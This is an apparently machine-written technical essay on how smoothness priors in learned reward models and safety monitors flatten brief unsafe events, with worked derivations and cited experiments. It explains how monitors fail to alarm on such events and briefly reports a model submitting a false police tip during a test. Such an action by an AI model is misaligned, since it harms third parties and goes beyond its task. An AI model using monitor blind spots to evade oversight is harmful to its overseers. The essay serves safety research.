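# Smoothness priors on learned rewards and the brief events they hide

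## What a smoothness prior is and why brief events are its hard case

A reward model is a learned function that takes a record of what an agent did, such as a robot's camera images or a language model's text, and outputs a numerical score for the whole record or for each step. Developers train reward models when they cannot write the goal as a formula. For example, a person can see in a video that a robot tore the napkin it was folding, but few people could describe the tear in terms of pixels or joint angles. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, define a robot reward model as a map from a sequence of observations and a written instruction to a sequence of step rewards. Developers can use a reward model to train a policy, the program that picks the agent's actions, to earn high scores. They can also have an unchanged policy propose several actions and carry out the one that scores best,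 or use the reward model as a monitor that raises an alarm when a score falls too low.

A smoothness prior is any part of a reward model's training or design that favours functions whose scores change little over time or between similar inputs. Such priors are common, and developers have good reasons for using them. Their predictable weakness is brief events, because an important event that lasts one or two steps has much the same shape as the noise that smoothing is meant to remove.

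### Learning step rewards from comparisons

Many reward models come from comparisons, because people often find it easier to say which of two clips is better than to score each clip consistently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled this method up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They cut trajectories (the full sequence of steps in each run) into clips of one to two seconds and showed them to contractors in pairs. The contractors chose the better clip, called a tie, or said they could not compare the two. With 700 judgements, simulated robots learned most of their tasks nearly as well as with the true reward. The team collected 5,500 judgements for Atari games.

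The step from choices to numbers relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it, every item has a hidden strength, and people's choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. Christiano and colleagues took the strength of a segment to be the exponential of its summed step rewards:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

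Here σ¹ and σ² are the two segments, o and a are the observation and action at each step, r̂ is the learned reward, and the left side is the predicted probability that a person prefers σ¹. That probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. Training adjusts r̂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's choice.

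Suppose a trajectory has 100 steps, with one unsafe step somewhere in the middle. The correct reward is −10 for that step and 0 for every other step, so the correct return, the sum of the step rewards, is −10. A person compares this trajectory with a safe one whose return is 0. With the correct rewards, the formula gives a 99.995% chance that the person prefers the safe one. But a reward model that gives −0.1 to each of the 100 steps produces the same return, and therefore the same probability and the same loss. So does one that gives −1 to ten steps around the event and 0 to the rest. The comparison therefore provides information about the total reward but not about which step was unsafe.

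It does not determine the total very well either. If the model scores the unsafe step at −5 instead of −10, the predicted preference for the safe trajectory only falls to 99.3%. People choosing according to the −5 score would pick the unsafe trajectory about once in 150 comparisons, compared with once in 22,000 for the −10 score. A few hundred labels of this kind are hardly enough to distinguish the two scores. Comparisons with trajectories of intermediate badness would distinguish them better, if the dataset includes any.

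### What a regulariser adds

When many functions fit the labels about equally well, something other than the labels has to pick one. A regulariser is an extra term in the loss that makes some functions more expensive than others, whatever the labels say:

total loss = misfit to the comparisons + λ × penalty

If the penalty measures how rough the reward function is, λ is the smoothing strength. At λ = 0 training fits only the labels, and as λ grows the learned function becomes smoother but fits the labels less accurately. Statisticians call the assumption behind such a term a prior, because it expresses which functions are plausible before any data are seen. Some regularisers encourage smoothness only indirectly. Christiano and colleagues, for example, restrained sharp changes by penalising the squared size of the network's weights, and tuned the strength so that the loss on held-out comparisons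 stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

Smoothness can refer to two different assumptions, which Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) list separately in *Representation Learning*. The first is that similar inputs have similar outputs (if x ≈ y, then f(x) ≈ f(y)). The second, which they call temporal coherence, is that consecutive observations tend to share the same relevant properties, and a developer can enforce it by penalising changes over time. The corresponding terms for reward models are latent smoothness, which means that inputs close together in the model's internal representation get similar scores, and temporal smoothness, which means that neighbouring time steps get similar scores.

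Two steps can be close in time but far apart in the representation, or the reverse. If a glass slips from a gripper between one frame and the next, the frames are neighbours in time, though a good representation would place them far apart. Temporal smoothness pulls their scores together. If an agent deletes a scratch folder on Monday and a customer database on Thursday with almost the same command, a poor representation may place those steps close together even though they are days apart. Latent smoothness then pulls their scores together. A developer who removes one of the two priors still has to address the other separately.

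### Why developers smooth

The most basic reason, which the 100-step example illustrates, is that many different rewards can fit the same data on behaviour. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) met the same problem in *Guided Cost Learning*, where they learned costs (rewards with the sign reversed) from demonstrations instead of comparisons. Flexible models such as neural networks make the ambiguity worse because they lack the structure that hand-designed features used to impose. Finn and colleagues concluded that such models need much stronger regularisation.

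Brief events are harder to learn from comparisons when the segments are longer. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip, partly because people need some context to understand what they see, but less useful per frame. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH! Sample-efficient Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning for Long-horizon Adversarial tasks*, compared whole games of capture-the-flag between robot boats and used only one time step in forty to keep the computation manageable. The comparison loss cannot adjust the rewards of states that fall between the samples, which they give as a reason for adding a smoothness term. This is a sensible way to fill the gaps, but with this sampling, an event that lasts a single time step has only a one-in-forty chance of entering the comparison.

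Labels are noisy as well as few. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for an unreliable labeller, since it predicts probabilities. Christiano and colleagues thought this insufficient because the model's error rate goes to zero as the difference between segments grows, while real people still make mistakes when the answer is obvious. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. A flexible network can still fit a mistaken label by learning a dip in the reward at some harmless moment. A smoothness prior penalizes that dip, but it also penalizes correct dips because the penalty depends only on the shape of the scores.

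A smooth reward can also be easier for a policy to learn from. An agent that starts by acting almost at random will seldom reach a reward given only at one distant point, but it can follow rewards that rise gradually towards that point. For this reason, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, penalise changes in reward along a trajectory, and they report that this works well in practice. Christiano and colleagues used no such penalty, but with 1,400 synthetic labels their simulated robots did slightly better when trained on the learned reward than on the true one. They tentatively suggest that the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before high reward. Smoothing might help with negative rewards in the same way. If the reward begins to fall a few steps before a collision, the policy gets an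 earlier signal than if it drops only on impact.

### What makes an event brief

A smoothness prior works as long as the true reward is itself smooth. *State Representation Learning for Control* (2018) states this assumption for a related technique, the slowness principle, which trains a robot's internal representation to change little from step to step. The principle assumes that interesting features vary slowly and that a radical change in the environment is improbable. The survey adds that slowness alone would drive the representation to a constant, so developers have to balance it with a term that rewards variation. In a reward model, the labels provide that balance, but there may be almost none for a rare event.

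A brief event is something important that lasts one or a few steps of a long trajectory. Its depth is how far the correct reward drops, its duration is how many steps the reward stays down, and its frequency is how often such events occur across trajectories. The unsafe step in the example has depth 10 and duration 1. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that in July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site with a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four categories of unintended action. Nobody has attributed the tip to reward smoothing.

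Whether smoothing helps or hurts depends on how long the event lasts. Suppose that each step score in the example has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3, and that an alarm goes off whenever a score is below −5. The alarm fires on the unsafe step 95% of the time, but it also fires on about five harmless steps in every run, so people would soon switch it off. Averaging each score with its four nearest neighbours reduces the error's standard deviation to 1.3 and false alarms to roughly one per hundred runs. But it also shrinks the drop from 10 to 2, leaving a chance of about 6% at most that the alarm fires on the event. If the unsafe behaviour had lasted five steps, the average at its centre would have kept the full drop of 10, and the alarm would have fired almost every time.

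Frequency matters earlier too, when people label the data. Seven hundred comparisons contain 1,400 segments. If one segment in a thousand contains the event and the developer draws segments at random, the chance that no labeller ever sees it is about one in four. Bengio and colleagues explain that, in general, a learner that relies on smoothness alone needs examples to cover every variation in the function it is learning. Where it has no examples, it falls back on the scores of the surroundings. Removing the smoothness prior does not solve this, because an unsmoothed model has no examples of the event either.

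### Three ways to be invisible

An event can be invisible in three places, and a model may reveal it in some but not others. It is invisible at the step if the step score does not drop when it happens, in the return if the trajectory containing it does not rank below an otherwise comparable trajectory without it, and to the monitor if no alarm goes off. The table shows the 100-step example under four combinations of learned scores and alarm rules, with a safe trajectory of return 0 for comparison.

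| Learned scores | Alarm rule | Drop at the unsafe step? | Return lower than the safe run's? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 at the unsafe step, 0 elsewhere | any step below −5 | yes | yes (−10) | yes |
| −0.1 at every step | any step below −5 | no | yes (−10) | no |
| −10 at the unsafe step, +0.15 elsewhere | any step below −5 | yes | no (+4.85) | yes |
| −10 at the unsafe step, 0 elsewhere | mean of the run below −1 | yes | yes (−10) | no |

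Spreading the penalty evenly keeps the ranking right, so a developer who only checks how well the model ranks whole trajectories will find nothing wrong. But a policy in training gets no information about which action to avoid. The +0.15 row could arise if the unsafe action is a shortcut that brings the agent sooner to states the model scores highly. Selection by return then still favours the unsafe run, even though the penalty is fully intact. In the last row, the reward model is perfect and the error comes from the pooling, the rule that combines many step scores into one.

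Real reward models fail in at least two of these ways. Tian and colleagues gave a robot the task of lifting a lid with two hands and setting it down without touching a nearby bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models they tested still gave high scores. When another robot spilled nuts beside the plate it was pouring them onto, two of the three models kept raising their scores frame by frame. In these cases, the step rewards did not reflect the accident. To test the return, Tian and colleagues summed the step rewards over recorded robot runs and compared the resulting order with human evaluators' scores. The models ordered 72 to 77% of pairs correctly on picking and placing objects, but only 52 to 62% on tool use, where guessing would get 50%. Those errors involve clumsy and unfinished work as well as short accidents, so the percentages do not isolate failures on brief events.

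Tian and colleagues blame the scarcity of failures in robot training data rather than smoothing. Their account is plausible, and it makes diagnosis harder because a score that stays flat through an accident may result from a smoothness prior, missing examples, or both. To separate these causes, a developer has to vary the smoothing strength while holding the data fixed.

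## Penalties on change over time: how they flatten a one-step drop

The smoothing strength λ is easiest to study when the penalty acts directly on step-to-step changes in the score. Three published methods for learning rewards use such penalties. How each method measures change determines whether a one-step drop shrinks, disappears or spreads over the surrounding steps.

### Three published penalties

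Finn and colleagues put two penalties into their 2016 method, and later work borrowed from them. Because the method learns costs, an unsafe step appears as a spike upwards. The first penalty acts on the second difference, which is the change in the change:

$$g_{\text{lcr}}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[(c_{t+1} - c_t) - (c_t - c_{t-1})\big]^2$$

Here c is the cost at each step. The penalty is zero when the cost rises or falls by the same amount at every step. Rapid fluctuations in a learned cost are often a sign of overfitting, and removing them makes the cost easier for a policy to optimise. Finn and colleagues acknowledged that the cost sometimes should change slope sharply, but slowly changing costs could capture every behaviour in their experiments.

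The second penalty applies only to demonstrations, on the grounds that a person who shows a robot how to reach a target usually makes steady progress:

$$g_{\text{mono}}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[\max(0,\; c_t - c_{t-1} - 1)\big]^2$$

This term does not penalize falling costs or rises of up to 1 per step. A one-step spike of 10 adds 81 to it, all from the rise, and adds 600 (10² + 20² + 10²) to the first term.

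Finn and colleagues removed the penalties one at a time in simulated reaching and peg-insertion tasks, and found that the second-difference term improved performance in all four settings and the monotonic term in three. Without the second-difference term, the robot never got the peg into the hole. With both terms, a real robot learned to put a plate into the correct slot of a dish rack, and succeeded every time without breaking the plate. A robot trained with an earlier, hand-written cost function had cracked a plate during training. A heavily smoothed cost can therefore coexist with gentle behaviour, at least when people have demonstrated that behaviour. But the removal experiments covered only the simulated tasks, so they don't show how the penalties affected the plate task.

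Crowley and colleagues penalise absolute differences instead of squared ones. For each pair of capture-the-flag games, their method SPLASH adds

$$\lambda_1 \,\text{mean}\,|r_{t+1} - r_t| \;+\; \lambda_2 \,\text{mean}\,|r_{t+2} - 2r_{t+1} + r_t|$$

with λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 20. The means run over the samples of both games, and consecutive samples lie 40 time steps apart. Besides filling the gaps between samples, the stated purpose is a smooth reward that suits reinforcement learning.

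Crowley and colleagues support the smoothness penalty with a plot of the learned reward over one game, with each flag capture marked. Under the full method, the reward rises when the blue team scores and falls when the red team does. They then remove three components one at a time, including the smoothness penalty, and conclude that the components reduce noise and help the reward track progress. That is a fair reading of one game, but a capture is an easy case for a smoothed reward because it changes the score for the rest of the game, and the reward model receives the number of captures as an input at every later step. A collision that left the score unchanged would have been a harder test. The games on the Charles River also do not show that the smoother reward is easier to learn from, because the policy steering those boats imitated human players and had not trained on the learned reward.

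Brown and colleagues cite the 2016 penalties as their inspiration but use the squared first difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} (r_k - r_{k-1})^2$$

The sum runs over full trajectories, and n is the number of steps in each. The term has no adjustable weight in the loss, so its λ is effectively 1. The experiments compare types of feedback and rival methods but keep the penalty the same.

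### Squared differences keep a fraction of the depth

The effect on an unsafe step is simplest to calculate when every step already has a target score. Take the 100-step trajectory with a target of −10 at one step in the middle and 0 elsewhere, and let the model choose any scores z to minimise

$$\sum_t (z_t - y_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t (z_{t+1} - z_t)^2$$

where y is the target. Statisticians have smoothed measurements in this way for more than a century, and Mulder, Lagendijk and Vos (2025), in *Resolving features and derivatives in noisy data using weighted Whittaker–Henderson smoothing*, give the general solution. Setting the derivative for each step to zero gives

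$$(1 + 2\lambda)\, z_t - \lambda\,(z_{t-1} + z_{t+1}) = y_t$$

Away from the event the right side is 0, and the scores shrink by a constant factor ρ with each step of distance. Substituting this back gives a quadratic equation for ρ, whose solution below 1 is

$$\rho = \frac{1 + 2\lambda - \sqrt{1 + 4\lambda}}{2\lambda}$$

At the event itself the equation then reduces to

$$z_{\text{event}} = \frac{-10}{\sqrt{1 + 4\lambda}}$$

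With λ = 1, the unsafe step scores −4.5. With λ = 10, it scores −1.6, and the three nearest steps on each side score −1.1, −0.8 and −0.6, in order of distance. With λ = 100, it scores only −0.5. For large λ, the fraction of the drop that survives is close to 1/(2√λ), which is also the height of the smoothing curve that Mulder and colleagues derive for continuous data. An alarm set at −5 misses the event once λ exceeds 0.75.

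Smoothing does not change the sum of the scores. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences between them, and therefore the penalty, unchanged. At the minimum, no such shift can improve the fit, so the errors z − y must add up to zero. The smoothed scores therefore sum to −10 for every λ, and the same argument holds for any penalty that depends only on differences. As λ grows without limit, the score at each of the 100 steps approaches −0.1.

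Lowering the alarm threshold can catch a one-step drop after smoothing, but with more false alarms than without smoothing, because smoothing shrinks the drop more than the noise. Suppose each target carries an independent error with a standard deviation of 3. Smoothing at λ = 10 cuts the standard deviation to 0.85, but the ratio of drop to noise falls from 3.3 to 1.8. An alarm set to catch the unsafe step half the time would go off on about one harmless step in 2,300 without smoothing, and on about one in 30 with it. Smoothing makes an event that lasts five steps easier to detect, because the same λ leaves −5.5 at its centre and the ratio rises from 3.3 to 6.5.

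*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) builds a detector of corrupted rewards on the assumption that the true reward is smooth and the corruption spiky. A correct −10 at a single unsafe step also fits that description of corruption. However, smoothing can preserve a peak's position better than its height. *Optimal smoothing parameter in Eilers-Whittaker smoother* (2025) reports that squared-difference smoothing sometimes underestimates very narrow peaks in measured spectra, but still puts each maximum in the right place when λ is well chosen. In the 100-step example, the lowest score also stays at the unsafe step for every finite λ. A person who already knows that something went wrong could find the step by looking for the minimum, even though no alarm went off.

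### Absolute differences subtract a fixed amount

With absolute differences the arithmetic is different. Let the loss be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t (z_t - y_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t |z_{t+1} - z_t|$$

and consider an event of depth A that lasts w steps in a long flat stretch. Raising the scores of the whole event by a small amount δ shortens the step down at its start and the step up at its end, which saves 2λδ. It also worsens the fit at w steps, at a cost of wδ²/2. The two effects balance at δ = 2λ/w, so the event loses 2λ/w of its depth. If that is as large as A, the event disappears, which happens when A·w is at most about 2λ. The surroundings sink slightly and keep the sum constant.

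At λ = 5, a one-step event of depth 10 loses all of its depth, and every step of the 100-step trajectory scores −0.1. A penalty on squared differences approaches this result only as λ grows without limit. An event of the same depth that lasts five steps loses 2 and still scores −8 at each step.

*Revisit 1D Total Variation restoration problem with new real-time algorithms* (Liu, Perrodin and colleagues, 2020) derives the general rule for this kind of smoothing. As λ increases, the lowest and highest segments move towards their neighbours at a speed inversely proportional to their length, and segments merge when they meet. A one-step event is the shortest possible segment, so it moves fastest.

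The table compares the two penalties on four events. The second loss has half the squared error and λ = 5. Doubling it gives the full squared error and λ = 10, so both columns use the same weight.

| Correct event | Score left with squared differences, λ = 10 | Score left with absolute differences, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 for 1 step | −1.6 | no drop left |
| −10 for 5 steps | −5.5 at the centre | −8 |
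| −100 for 1 step | −15.6 | −90 |
| −1 for 25 steps | −0.98 at the centre | −0.6 |

A penalty on squared differences shrinks every one-step drop by the same proportion. A penalty on absolute differences takes a fixed amount off one-step drops, so it erases moderate ones completely and barely changes enormous ones. The absolute form is therefore better when the correct drop for a disaster is far larger than anything else in the data, and the squared form is better when a faint trace of the drop is more useful than none. Neither result holds exactly for a neural network, because it cannot set each step's score separately.

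### Second differences favour straight lines

A penalty on second differences discourages bending. It is zero on a straight slope, however steep, because the change from step to step is constant. With squared second differences, a one-step drop to −10 and back has a penalty of 600. A V-shaped dip that takes ten steps to reach −10 and ten to return has a penalty of only 6, because its three bends are gentle. A penalty on absolute first differences is 20 for both shapes.

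Added to the squared error to step targets, a penalty on squared second differences at λ = 10 leaves the lone drop at −2.1, slightly deeper than a penalty on first differences does. The smoothed curve also overshoots, which Mulder and colleagues call ringing. Scores rise above zero from about six steps away and reach +0.08 at eight steps, so steps that lead up to something unsafe get a slightly positive reward.

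When λ is very large, only the straight line remains. Yoshizawa (2026) proves this limit in *A Generalized Ridge Regression and Convolutional LASSO* for the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which uses this same penalty and which economists use to separate trends from cycles. If the unsafe step comes in the middle of the 100-step trajectory, the line is practically flat at −0.1. If it is the last step, as in a crash that ends the run, the line slopes from +0.19 at the start to −0.39 at the end. The return is still −10, but the opening steps now look better than average and the crash appears only as the lowest point of a slow decline.

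Penalizing absolute second differences produces a chain of straight pieces with a few kinks. Yoshizawa applied a differentiable version of this penalty to five years of share prices for the chipmaker Nvidia. The few kinks in the fit fell close to 11 November 2016, when the price jumped 29.8% in one session, and to the faster growth that followed. A kink could describe this change because it lasted. A one-day crash that reversed the next morning would need three kinks close together, and the penalty would apply to all of them.

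SPLASH combines penalties on absolute first and second differences, as does *RobustTrend* (2019), a filter for extracting trends from time series. The first-difference penalty suits signals that stay level and occasionally jump, and the second-difference penalty suits signals made of straight slopes. Together they suit most changes in a game score or a task's progress, but a one-step drop fits neither pattern.

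### Comparison labels leave the location open

Reward models trained on comparisons are fitted only to sums of per-step scores, with no target for each step. *PAWS* (2026) warns that later policy updates then depend on arbitrary per-step scores from the learned model. A smoothness penalty makes these scores less arbitrary by consistently selecting the flattest ones that fit.

Even a weak penalty flattens the drop if the data determine only the total reward and the model can score every step independently. Every way of dividing that total among the steps then fits the data equally well, so any λ above zero selects an even −0.1 per step, which incurs no penalty. With step targets, the data favour a reward near −10 at the unsafe step, and λ has to be large to overcome them.

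In practice, the reward model can't spread the drop in reward over the whole unsafe run, because it scores states and actions, and different trajectories share many of them. Suppose the other 99 steps of the unsafe run look just like the steps of the safe run. Lowering their scores lowers both returns and does nothing to make the model prefer the safe run. Only the gap D between the unsafe step and the ordinary steps affects the preference, so the drop has to stay at the unsafe step, and λ determines how deep it is.

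Consider one such pair, labelled correctly, with the squared first difference averaged over steps and over both runs. The loss is

$$\log(1 + e^{-D}) + \frac{D^2}{99}$$

and its minimum lies at D ≈ 2.8. The model prefers the safe run with a probability of 94%, which most developers would find satisfactory, but the unsafe step has lost almost three quarters of its depth. Without any regulariser the outcome would not be correct either. If every label favours the safe run, a larger gap always reduces the loss, and D grows for as long as training continues.

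With the SPLASH penalty and its published weights, the same pair produces no drop at all for a single-sample event. Each unit of depth adds 0.51 to the penalty but lowers the comparison loss by at most 0.5, so the best depth is zero. If the event covers five samples, the best depth is 0.44 at each, enough for a 90% preference. A single-sample event also keeps a drop, of depth 1.1, if the trajectories have 200 samples instead of 100, because the penalty is a mean and one drop adds less to it in a longer trajectory. These figures assume that the two trajectories differ only in the event. Real games differ in many ways at once, and the drop may be deeper if the event tends to occur together with other bad play.

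Before a robot arm hits a bowl, it usually tilts towards the bowl for a while. If ten steps of tilting and impact occur only in unsafe runs, the model can assign each step a reward of −0.66. The total of −6.6 gives a 99.9% preference for the safe run, and the loss, including the smoothness penalty, is 0.006. A sharp drop at the impact alone has a loss of at least 0.14. The spread-out drop is both smoother and a better fit to the labels, so a developer who compares losses would choose it.

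This changes if the data include near misses, in which the arm tilts towards the bowl, pulls back and finishes safely, because penalising the tilt also lowers the return of those safe runs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if two reward functions give every possible trajectory the same return, they can differ only by potential shaping, except on transitions that can never occur. Potential shaping assigns a number to every state, with zero at the start. It then adds the next state's number (discounted, if later rewards count for less) to each transition's reward and subtracts the current state's number. These numbers cancel out over the run.

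A reward of this kind could still assign −1 to each of ten steps towards the bowl and 0 to the impact. But it would have to add back the accumulated 10 whenever the arm turned away, and the smoothness penalty also applies to that sudden jump. So the more near misses the comparisons contain, the less a model gains by moving the accident's penalty to other steps.

### Why λ does not transfer between papers

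The effect of a published λ depends on the rest of the loss. Liu and colleagues use the full squared error where the derivation above uses half, so their formula reduces an event's depth by λ/w instead of 2λ/w. Summing the changes instead of averaging them has a much larger effect, multiplying the penalty by 99 in a 100-step trajectory. The table shows the penalty under each of the three methods for the same lone drop of 10 in a single run of 100 scored steps.

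| Method | Penalised change | Added up or averaged | Fitted to | Charge for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn and colleagues | squared second difference | added up | demonstrations against sampled behaviour | 600 × weight |
| Crowley and colleagues | absolute first and second differences, weights 10 and 20 | averaged | comparisons of whole games | 10.2 |
| Brown and colleagues | squared first difference | averaged | comparisons and ranked demonstrations | 2.0 |

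Even these penalty values do not measure the penalty's strength, because its effect also depends on the scale of the data loss. Brown and colleagues divide their comparison loss by the length of the trajectories or segments to keep training steps similar in size. In the one-pair example, with a comparison covering all 100 steps, this division would reduce D from 2.8 to 0.22 and the predicted preference from 94% to 55%, although the penalty has not changed.

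The effect of a given λ also depends on the reward's units and the sampling rate. Doubling every score doubles an absolute penalty and quadruples a squared one. Where the reward changes at a steady pace, samples taken 40 steps apart differ 40 times as much as neighbouring steps. A developer who copies λ = 10 from one method into another could get anything from a negligible penalty to one that removes every short drop. Publishing the fraction of a known test drop's depth that remains under the penalty would be more informative than publishing λ.

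### Experiments that vary the smoothing strength

No published experiment appears to have varied λ and counted how many brief unsafe events the reward model still detects. The closest is in *ConBaT* (Meng, Vemprala and colleagues, 2023), which tested a learned safety score on a simulated car with a laser range sensor, driving through a map of a real office. A network called a critic learned to give positive scores to safe states and negative scores to crashes. While the car drove, the system predicted the score of the next state and corrected the steering if that score was too low.

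The training loss included a penalty on fast drops:

$$\max\big(0,\; 0.9\,C(s_t) - C(s_{t+1})\big)$$

where C is the critic's score of a state. Rises are free, and a positive score can fall by up to 10% per step at no cost. Meng and colleagues trained the critic with ten different weights on this term and measured how often the car crashed.

| Weight of the smoothness term | Runs ending in a crash |
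|---|---|
| no critic at all | 35% |
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.1 to 2 | 66–91% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 20 | 30% |
| 50 | 35% |

A critic trained without the smoothness penalty performed worse than no critic at all. Meng and colleagues explain that with a small weight on the penalty, the score does not fall early enough to keep the car out of danger, while too large a weight blurs the distinction between safe and unsafe states. At a weight of 50, the crash rate and average run length match the figures without a critic to the last digit, most likely because the critic never intervened. The penalty raises the loss whenever a score changes from positive to negative, so with a large enough weight, the critic can achieve a lower loss by scoring every state as safe.

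This is good evidence that moderate smoothing can prevent accidents and that strong smoothing can stop a monitor from raising alarms. But a crash rate doesn't measure how often a monitor detects events. A car also approaches a wall gradually, so a safety score that declines over several steps is correct. An event with no visible approach, such as a single wrong command, has no earlier steps in which a smoothed score could usefully start to fall.

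Brown and colleagues included a task with this kind of sudden penalty, but they did not vary the smoothing. In Cliff Walking, an agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff. The reward is −1 for each step, −100 for a step over the edge, which also sends the agent back to the start, and 5 for each step spent waiting at the goal. An agent that neither falls nor reaches the goal scores −250 over the 250 steps. Policies trained on preferences alone ended at −252 on average, so they had learned to avoid the edge but not to reach the goal. The one-step penalty had evidently survived the smoothness term in some form. It may have helped that the penalty was very large, that trajectories on the small grid shared most of their states, and that the simulated labeller compared segments of only 16 steps.

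Positive demonstrations alone were less reliable. In three of 16 runs, the agent scored below −3,000 in at least one later round of training, which takes about 28 falls in 250 steps. The same happened in two of 16 runs with all three kinds of feedback, but in none of the 16 with preferences alone or the 16 with positive and negative demonstrations together. Sixteen runs per condition are too few to rank the kinds of feedback. But the smoothness term was the same in every condition, so it cannot by itself explain why some agents kept walking off the cliff.

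## Smoothness in the representation: when safe and unsafe look alike to the model

Smoothness in the latent representation can give an unsafe step nearly the same score as the steps around it, even if the loss has no penalty on differences between successive scores. The representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers from which a neural network computes the score. How much two inputs' scores can differ depends on how far apart their embeddings are and how steeply the score can change between them. Gaussian-process kernels and Lipschitz limits restrict the steepness, while compressed latent spaces and embeddings learned from neighbouring frames reduce the distance.

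### Kernel length scales

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel specifies how strongly the values at two inputs correlate before any labels arrive. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, modelled the reward in this way and learned it from people's choices between pairs of robot trajectories. The model receives a few hand-picked features of each trajectory. In a driving simulation, these were the distance to the other car, the speed, the heading angle and the distance to the closest lane centre. Apart from a correction that fixes the reward of one reference point at zero, the kernel is

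$$k(\Psi, \Psi') = \exp\left(-\theta\,\|\Psi - \Psi'\|^2\right)$$

where Ψ and Ψ′ are the feature lists of two trajectories. The parameter θ determines the length scale, ℓ = 1/√(2θ). Trajectories one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and trajectories three length scales apart have almost none. At a fifth of a length scale the correlation is 0.98, which means that the two rewards should typically differ by only a fifth of the usual spread of rewards. A car that scrapes another and a car that passes it with a hand's width to spare could easily be that close, because all four features almost agree.

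Suppose the correct rewards are −10 for the scrape and 0 for the near miss, and the model receives one label for each. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the labels be direct scores instead of comparisons, with a noise variance of a tenth of the prior variance. The labels happen to be exactly right, but the model has to allow for noise. It therefore shrinks the average of the two labels and the gap between them, by very different factors:

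$$\text{average} = -5 \times \frac{1.98}{1.98 + 0.1} \approx -4.8 \qquad \text{gap} = 10 \times \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.1} \approx 1.7$$

The correlation between the scrape and the near miss is 0.98, and adding it to one and subtracting it from one gives 1.98 and 0.02. The average of the two scores keeps 95% of its size, but the gap between them keeps only a sixth, so the scrape scores −5.6 and the near miss −3.9. More labels reduce the effective noise, but the results depend on where those labels are.

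| Labels for the scrape | Labels for the near miss | Score of the scrape | Score of the near miss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −5.6 | −3.9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1 | −9.3 | −6.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 | −8.3 | −1.6 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 100 | −2.9 | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 100 | −8.0 | −0.2 | 7.8 |

Ten labels for the scrape alone nearly restore its depth, but they also lower the learned reward for the near miss. As long as the near miss has only one label, the gap can't exceed 3.0, however often people label the scrape. The resulting model still detects the scrape but is too cautious about the near miss. The fourth row is more typical of rare events, because safe passes are much more common than scrapes. In that row, an alarm set at −5 misses the scrape. Nine more labels for the scrape solve the problem, so a kernel delays learning a sharp distinction but doesn't prevent it.

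A shorter length scale would also help. If it were a fifth as long, one label for each trajectory would be enough to give a gap of 8.0. But each label would then inform a much smaller neighbourhood, so with four features, covering the same space would take roughly 5⁴ = 625 times as many labels. Shortening the scale only for the distance to the other car would require five times as many.

The main argument for a smooth kernel is that it can learn from few comparisons. In a user study by Bıyık and colleagues, ten people taught a robot a variant of mini-golf. After 15 well-chosen comparisons per person, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of held-out choices, against 62% for a reward that was linear in the features. But the study did not test pairs of very similar trajectories, and two parts of the method tend to exclude them. For the simulated tests, the team kept only trajectories that lay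 some minimum distance apart, so that uninteresting behaviour would not dominate. This is sensible, but it removes the pairs that would show whether the model can tell a scrape from a near miss. The method also favours comparisons with high expected information. Comparing a trajectory with itself has an expected information of zero, and comparing two with almost identical features has hardly more, so a person would seldom be asked to choose between the scrape and the near miss.

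### Limits on the slope

A function is Lipschitz-continuous with constant L if, for any two inputs,

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

The reward gap is then at most L times the distance. If L = 2 and a safe and an unsafe state are 0.5 apart, their scores differ by at most 1. With equally many labels of 0 and −10, the closest fit is −4.5 for the safe state and −5.5 for the unsafe one. If safe labels outnumber unsafe ones by a hundred to one, the closest fit is about −0.1 and −1.1. Collecting ten times as many labels of both kinds changes neither result, because a Lipschitz limit holds however many labels there are, which makes it stricter than a kernel.

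The limit also enforces temporal smoothness wherever states change slowly. If no state moves more than 0.5 per time step, no score in this example can change by more than 1 per step. To reach −10, the reward must start falling at least 5 units away from the unsafe state. This gradual fall is useful near a cliff edge, but when a harmless command differs from a destructive one by a single character, the limit either penalises the harmless command or, more likely, leaves the destructive one with a mild score.

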